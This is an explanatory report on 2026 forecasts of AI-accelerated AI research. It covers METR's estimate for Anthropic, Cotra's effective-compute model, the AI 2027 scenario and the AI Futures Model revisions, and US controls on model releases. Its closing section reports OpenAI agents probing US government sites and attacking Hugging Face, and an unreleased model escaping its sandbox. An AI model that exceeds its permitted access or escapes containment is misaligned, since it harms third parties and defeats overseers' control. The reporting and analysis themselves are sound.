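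It treats a model's capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic has called those gains compute multipliers. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better algorithms had to supply the whole acceleration. Let s be the overall speed-up and r the old growth rate of training compute divided by the old growth rate of the multipliers. The multipliers then have to grow faster by this factor:

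m = s + (s − 1)r

With s = 2, m is 3 if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally (r = 1), 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute (r = 0.5), and 4 if compute contributed twice as much as algorithms (r = 2). Cotra's estimate was about 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The step also assumes that each doubling of effective compute still adds the same number of points to the index. If newer tests suit newer models, some of the index's acceleration doesn't reflect faster growth in effective compute.

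Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gave labour and experiment compute equal weight:

m = L^0.5 × E^0.5

L is the gain in labour, and E is the gain in experiment compute beyond its old trend. If E is 1, L is the square of m, so speeding up the multipliers by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

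The calculation is most sensitive to this step. The range would be 2.7 to 4.8 if labour's weight were 0.7, and 10 to 39 if it were 0.3. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, the required labour gain would halve, to between 2 and 4.5. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not quite the same as ruling out more compute for experiments.

The formula also lets labour make up for scarce compute without limit. Researchers can perhaps save compute by running fewer and better experiments, but only up to a point. If every useful idea needed a fixed amount of compute, extra labour would eventually add nothing, and Anthropic couldn't have doubled its progress this way however fast its researchers worked.

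Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growing compute used to offset this, but a company that moves twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Suppose that a year of progress at the old pace makes further progress 1.5 times as hard, and that hiring and new compute offset exactly that much. At double the pace, a year makes further progress 2.25 times as hard (1.5²), which leaves AI to make up another factor of 1.5. Because labour has a weight of one half, AI's contribution to labour has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. A fourfold gain at the start would have to become sixfold after six months and ninefold after a year to keep progress at twice the old rate.

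By this reasoning, Cotra raised the estimate from 4–9 times to "maybe" 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. The increase is unnecessary if a new method supplies new easy ideas. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain means each researcher gets ten days of their own work done per day, which differs from becoming a team of ten because ten people rarely do ten times one person's work.

The answer also depends heavily on METR's starting figure, which is uncertain. The next table assumes that labour and compute have equal weight, that AI caused the whole speed-up, and that ideas do not get harder to find.

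| Overall speed-up | Labour gain if r = 0.5 | Labour gain if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress thus becomes roughly 2 to 25 for labour. If AI supplied only 80% of the extra progress in a doubling, the 9 in the table would fall to about 4.6. "About ten times" is a reasonable middle estimate under Cotra's assumptions, but the data are far from sufficient to establish it.

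Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If we run Cotra's model backwards with r = 1, and ignore that ideas get harder to find, a 12-fold labour gain would make overall progress about 2.2 times faster. A sixfold gain would make it 1.7 times faster, so the acceleration would still be considerable if staff had overestimated their speedup by a factor of two.

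This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people are bad at answering such questions. For example, someone who finishes their coding in an hour instead of a day may feel eight times faster even though they still wait a week for the experiment to run.

Kwa tried to estimate the gain in researchers' productivity from Anthropic's code output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and every line of code needs the same amount of other work. Then even instant coding could at most double their code output. A much larger rise would suggest that AI is also speeding up the other work, that coding can replace some of it, or that the extra code is worth less. One commenter said that easier coding let them test more product ideas, but that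 they found good ones about as often as before. The assumptions and conclusion are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

If the labour gain keeps growing as models improve, each generation could arrive faster than the last. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It requires both this relationship and a very uncertain assumption about how well labour can replace compute to hold far outside the observed range.

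### How a forecast became a trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which safeguards its models need, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

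Because the policy includes the words "or expect", a forecast can be a reason to act. If the policy required observation alone, Anthropic might have to wait a long time to be sure, which matters because AI may be speeding up its own development. The interval around METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that wanted 95% confidence in a doubling would still not have it after a year of faster progress.

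The drawback is that the company can say "not yet" or "yes" on nearly the same evidence. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

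METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Such figures are too uncertain for this to be meaningfully different from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

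Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In early November, it said in the S-1 filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

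The choice of baseline also affects the observed part of the test. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate had been 18 index points a year, for instance, and the current rate were 29, progress would be 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9. A company could therefore accept METR's main estimate and still say in good faith that it had not observed a doubling.

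To forecast when Anthropic would announce that it had met the threshold, a forecaster would have needed to predict how the company would interpret its own policy as well as how fast its research would progress. Changing the word "expect" to "observe" could have moved the date by months, even if the models stayed the same.

### How far outsiders can rely on METR

There are good reasons to take the assessment seriously. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic beyond free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. It also has a record of disagreeing with the company. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically, but only because of other evidence, since it found Anthropic's argument inadequate. It also found that the company had counted a missing survey response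 as a negative one.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is mild support at best, because a company about to sell shares may want investors to hear that its research is speeding up. Pressure to slow down would give it the opposite incentive.

METR's independence has limits too. It needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR rightly disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, but outsiders can't check the work.

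How much to trust METR depends on the kind of claim. METR saw the training-compute figures, so to accept its statement that training compute did not grow faster, readers mainly have to believe that it read the figures correctly and reported them honestly. Readers can partly check the 1.9 on the index against public models. Attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI is a judgement about causes, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

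Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. It may well be, but some of the "most informative" evidence may have been informative because it kept the estimate from being higher.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks it 50% likely that AI is the main cause, and believes METR would reach its conclusion 90% of the time if this were true. If METR would also reach that conclusion 30% of the time when AI was not the main cause, the outsider should raise the estimate to 75%. If the evidence is so ambiguous that the 30% is really 50%, the estimate should rise only to 64%. Both are meaningful increases, but they leave the outsider well short of the confidence that published measurements might justify.

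In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders identify bad evaluators and lets companies learn from each other's safety work. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard, as METR more or less concedes when it says that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

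Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report. A less drastic option would be for Anthropic to publish some of the measures as ratios to their October 2025 values, without the underlying quantities, though a competitor could still learn from a ratio which part of the research had sped up.

METR could also test the hidden evidence without publishing it immediately. Anthropic has already shown METR forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR could lodge those forecasts and its own with a third party, then publish the errors once the model is out and the details are less sensitive. The errors would show whether people with the private data could predict the next model better than someone extending the public trend, though even accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that AI caused the acceleration.

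## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: forecasting when AI speeds up its own development

METR estimated how much faster one company was already improving its models. The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, tries to predict what such a speed-up will lead to. It published a scenario in April 2025 and a mathematical model that December, and has revised its forecast dates several times since. It made its largest revision in November 2026, five days after METR's assessment, because METR had reported an acceleration that was very unlikely under even the group's most aggressive forecast.

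### What the scenario forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In the story, unreliable agents appear in mid-2025, AI takes over much of the coding during 2026, and a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that is as productive as the company's programmers would be if each matched its best programmer, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. Superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

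The fast final stage requires AI to make research many times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the speed-ups the group assumed and objects that bottlenecks could prevent them. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much the whole job can speed up. The last column shows the law applied to each milestone.

| Milestone | Assumed research speed-up | Most of the original work that could stay at human speed |
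|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | 0.05% |

If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments to run, and AI can't shorten the wait, AI can make research at most ten times faster. The group would have to answer that better researchers need fewer experiments or learn more from each one.

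The title also misled people about the date. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, found the title odd because the forecasters' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 or 2033. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence and that its medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller amounts to each later year, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

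### Behind the scenario, ahead of the medians

The group made many of its predictions specific enough to score. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
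| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, which had grown mostly on schedule. The time horizon result was even more ambiguous. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as one version of the scenario's forecast and 0.66 times as fast as another, because the group's original graph contained an error.

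By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the increase. Their largest miss was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. China also had not merged its AI companies into a national project, although it does in the scenario.

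In the AI 2027 scenario, AI fully automates coding around the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 70% of the scenario's pace, this would take 30 months, until October 2027. At 90%, it would happen in March 2027. So events were behind the scenario but ahead of most of its authors' medians. Someone who treated the scenario as the group's central forecast would have wrongly concluded that the group had overestimated the pace of progress.

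Stretching the whole timetable by one factor assumes that the later stages will be late by the same proportion as the early ones. That is doubtful, since revenue and benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can run a research programme. The most relevant measure, AI's speed-up of software research, was far behind schedule in February. The group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

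### From more compute to faster research

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, which calculates how AI's contribution to research grows and feeds back into AI progress. Like Cotra's later calculation, it measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (S).

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. AI eventually reaches the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

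Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, but experiments also need compute. In the model, extra coding labour can partly make up for scarce compute, but each addition helps less. The group was extremely unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, giving a 90% range from 2 times to about 200 times.

The next step is automating research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Under the model's default settings, the best human researchers were about 3.7 times as productive per experiment as the median one. As AI's taste improves, AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken, and the company gets more from the same compute. An AI whose taste matches the best human's is called a Superhuman AI Researcher and could replace the whole research staff.

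Working against all this, ideas get harder to find. The model uses this equation:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency, S, improves. R is research effort, which combines the number of experiments with the taste of whoever chooses them, and β sets how quickly further progress gets harder. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R × S^(−β). Once a company's software has become ten times as efficient, the company needs about 3.2 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate if β is 0.5, and ten times as much if β is 1.

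Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI's coding and taste and so raises R. Progress accelerates if R grows faster than the difficulty. The group runs the calculation many times with different parameter values. In 38% of runs with Lifland's values, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last once AI had taken over all the research. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, although growing compute could still lead to superintelligence.

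### Five years of corrections

With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Little of the change came from new evidence.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less research speed-up before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
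| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments now need compute | 1 year |

The old model inadvertently assumed that software progress doesn't get harder. A bug also inflated its estimate of how much the AIs of the next few years would speed up research. The last row of the table is a partial concession to the point about bottlenecks.

A physicist had published a long critique of the original timelines model. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praised the specific objections but complained that the physicist held the forecast to the standards of a physics model. Nobody can forecast AI research with the precision of physics, and a rough model may still beat intuition. But checking a model for bugs and hidden assumptions is a much lower standard, and the group later estimated that failing to meet it had thrown its forecast off by several years. Lifland had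 partly protected against this by choosing a personal median of 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, reasoning that models usually leave out sources of delay.

### The assumption that moved the date by two decades

The December model still required an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The group made this estimate by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a length they thought would be enough. The result depended heavily on their guesses about how long the horizon must be and whether each doubling takes as long as the one before.

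The table shows how these guesses interact. It starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and assumes the first doubling takes four months. In the full model, doublings depend on effective compute rather than calendar time, but the arithmetic is similar.

| Horizon needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
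|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1 working year | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months |
| 100 working years | 33 months | 64 months | 143 months |

In superexponential growth, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If each takes 10% less, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the forecast. If each doubling instead takes longer than the last, an error in the threshold can shift the forecast by a decade.

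The group preferred superexponential growth because, if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. This theoretical argument is reasonable about the end of the trend, but it doesn't show that growth has already become superexponential. Kokotajlo pointed out that the faster growth since 2024 could come from a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning. Switching to a constant doubling time, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Setting that constant to the recent doubling time of four months brought the forecast back to 2030.

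In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that the AI Futures Model's parameter for superexponential growth could by itself move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to estimate this parameter precisely. The model had 33 parameters, so Kwa built one with eight that left out time horizons. Kwa assumed that AI never fully automates research and that the tasks left to humans limit the pace. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly, the effective amount of human labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f), so automating 50% of tasks doubles it and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

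Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research was 2032, which is some evidence that the larger model's conclusions didn't depend on its most questionable part. The evidence is limited because Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the project and took many parameter values from other timelines models or from asking around. Kwa also couldn't test the model on earlier years, since AI had done too little research before 2025 for the effect to show up.

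The two teams also disagreed about Kwa's formula, which lets compute replace labour without limit. Lifland objected that infinite compute would produce infinite progress with a fixed staff. Kwa answered that the ratio of labour to compute would change by only a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that mattered, so the two teams' formulas would give similar results. That seems right for a forecast of 2032, but the choice of formula matters more in the fastest simulations.

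### August 2026: coding speed and revenue

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the change to faster progress on METR's tasks and to Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. A change based on one forecaster's impression of a model is hard for others to reproduce, and in August the group added two other ways to set the threshold.

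The group's favourite measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other rows of the table each change one number.

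| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. Using the full model's value of 32 instead of 20 adds only four months. The weakness is now the starting value, which should be easier to measure but isn't yet. An earlier METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which was probably too high.

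The revenue method uses the leading AI company's revenue as a sign of how much useful work its models do. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group guessed how much revenue a company would have when it had just automated coding, then extended this relationship to that level, assuming slower growth than in the past. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sells instead of using for research.

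Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. This would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing parameters for it. The group combined the methods, made some personal adjustments and published these dates for the Automated Coder:

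| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before then, some members had been forecasting what would actually happen, while others had been forecasting what would happen if nobody slowed down, so their earlier disagreements are hard to interpret.

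### November 2026: an acceleration the model had nearly ruled out

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by at least that much by November at less than 4%, and the other forecasts were even lower.

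By this measure, events were now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. By the formula Cotra used, an overall acceleration of 1.7 times requires a larger software speed-up, of 2.1 to 2.4 times. In the August scoring, research speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario.

The failure concerns the part of the model that the group had worked hardest to correct. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which added two years to the December forecast. The old model had predicted higher speed-ups partly because of a bug, so its closer match with METR's result is only weak evidence in its favor. Even if the corrections for diminishing returns are all right, the new model could have underestimated how much work AI would do or how much that work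 would help. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

They then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher with several methods at once:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of each task AI does | late 2027 |
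| Extend the growing research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration from AI, which would make their dates too late. The labour method gives the latest date even though it uses self-reports, which are probably exaggerated. The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it accounts for parameter uncertainty. The fourth method gives July if we assume that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, so that the whole speed-up is recent, and December if we use the staff's own reports. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements can keep accelerating without more compute, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

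The filtered model is the only method that calculates the full feedback loop, and it put the median just three months after publication. But it relied on a small and unusual set of runs. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7 by November. Those runs tend to combine several aggressive assumptions, including AI that already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If something the model leaves out caused the acceleration, the selected runs match November's figure for the wrong reasons and may overestimate how fast progress will be afterwards.

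The forecast moved later when the group also required runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, which supports this worry. Runs that matched only the November estimate were typically below 1.2 in May and then climbed more steeply than the May estimate allowed.

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

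### Objections to the new dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had first endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with what people inferred from them. One objection concerns the last step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, so it does not affect the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the AI Futures Model, general ability follows research ability fairly directly. Someone who thinks that AI will need years of data from law offices, factories or hospitals can accept every number in METR's assessment without changing their date for superintelligence. The group itself had called its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

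Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more compute for experiments. METR had not ruled this out, and a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. If Anthropic did give its researchers more compute, the 1.7 is too high, and so are the speeds of all the runs that the filter kept.

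Tadepalli questions the staff's reports of working many times faster. Suppose that useful labour grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. A company whose researchers each worked seven times faster would then need 49 times as many people to match that speed without AI. It should therefore prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models, and Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The median respondent in OpenAI's survey would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier models, which by the same reasoning implies that the models make work only about 1.3 times faster.

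However, the OpenAI question compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, which was already capable, rather than with no AI. The 1.3 therefore measures the speedup from several months of progress. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers twice as fast, the total speedup would be 2.6. That is still far below seven, so Tadepalli still has reason to doubt the self-reports, but the survey can't support an estimate of the total speedup as low as 1.3.

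Tadepalli thinks forecasters also neglected the evidence from Google DeepMind's recovery. Its newest Gemini models caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to what METR described at Anthropic. If automated research were now the main source of progress, a company with less of it should have found catching up difficult. The recovery is modest evidence that automated research is not yet the main source, because, as Tadepalli concedes, Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better unreleased models. Naam's comparison with everyday research tasks supports the same conclusion.

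*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". It agreed with the direction of the change but asked why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Tadepalli thinks people updated too much in November, while Mowshowitz thinks they had updated too little before then. Both can be right if forecasters gave too little weight to the companies' statements and then treated METR's estimate as more exact than it was.

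### How wide should the intervals have been?

One surprise at 4% doesn't prove that the August model was badly calibrated. Also, nobody observed an acceleration of exactly 1.7. With AI responsible for 80% of the increase, METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 implies an acceleration from AI of about 1.2 to 2.1.

How much a forecaster should update depends on how much they trusted the original 4%. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the true acceleration were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who believed the 4% should then raise it to 20%. Someone who had started at 20%, because the model might be wrong in ways its parameters don't cover, should raise it to 60%. The group updated more like the second person, which was sensible but suggests that the model's published probabilities had never reflected all of the group's uncertainty.

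The August date intervals held up better. Kokotajlo and Halstead had each given a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland had given 10% by June, so the new dates were well within the range they considered possible. But the intervals were wide mainly on the late side, so their width did not mean the forecast was cautious about the next three months. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which left 43 years for delays and very little room for an earlier arrival.

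Kokotajlo's median had also moved to earlier dates twice, in April and August, before the larger move in November. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three moves in one direction could be chance, and in 2025 the group had moved its forecasts to later dates. But the pattern fits Mowshowitz's complaint that forecasters were slow to react.

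A different weakness of the November forecasts is that they are less independent than they look. All the authors read the same METR report, and several methods rely on Anthropic's index, its staff's self-reports or its automation figures. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, or if Anthropic was going through a temporary burst, most dates in the table would move later together.

A reader can allow for this by assigning some probability to the 1.7 being wrong. For example, someone might give a 60% chance that AI's contribution is as large as the group believes, with a 70% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if so and a 15% chance if not. The overall probability is then 48%, close to Mowshowitz's estimate. Lowering the 60% to 40% reduces it to 37%. Either figure would have seemed extreme in August, but both still mean that 2027 will more likely than not end without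 a Superhuman AI Researcher.

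## Release decisions of 2026: how developers and the US government change what can be forecast

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for such deliberate slowdowns. The US government also began asking companies to limit who could use their finished models. Some of these decisions change when a model will exist, while others change only when the public can use it or outsiders can test it.

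### From Mythos to an unpublished framework

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In early April it let about 50 organisations test the model on their own systems. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

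Later that month, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, which it had finished weeks earlier. The White House objected, partly because it was concerned about misuse and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model worse for the government, whose users included the National Security Agency (NSA).

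In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on advanced models after inviting AI executives to the signing. President Trump signed an order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the postponed draft nearly identical to the final text, while The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The two accounts may describe different drafts. A forecaster who had included the 90-day test when predicting a release date would have had to redo the forecast.

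The Federal Register published the final order in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. General release may come much later than this limited release.

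The review doesn't have to add 30 days to the schedule, though, because a company can run its own tests at the same time. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and no such framework existed then.

On 24 June, before the framework was due, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

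The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

That last question affects measurement because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models and publishes some of the results. If US agencies insisted on testing a model first, the British results would come out later even if the company had finished the model on time. If the rules barred sharing models with the institute, the public might never see an independent government test, because the American tests are classified.

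### Requests that companies may find hard to refuse

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The law firm Taft makes the same point in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models for voluntary testing by a Commerce Department centre. None of the reports on the April objection and the June request cites a law that would have let the government block the release.

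Conner still calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, with some justification. The government buys AI, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. A company may reasonably worry that refusing a request, even legally, would hurt its contracts. Forecasters need to know how often companies comply, but there are too few cases from a single year to estimate that.

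The evidence for these events also varies in quality. The executive order is public. Altman's remarks are attributed to him by name, but they come from press reports of an internal message. The source for the April objection is an official who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House probably objected, since two news organisations reported it, but outsiders know less about why. An official who wanted to keep computing power for the NSA would have had good reason to emphasise misuse.

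### When developers hold themselves back

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates OpenAI's first training pause to July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

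The second pause in training came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The company gave no date for resuming, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. The US government was less willing than OpenAI to halt training. That week Trump told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

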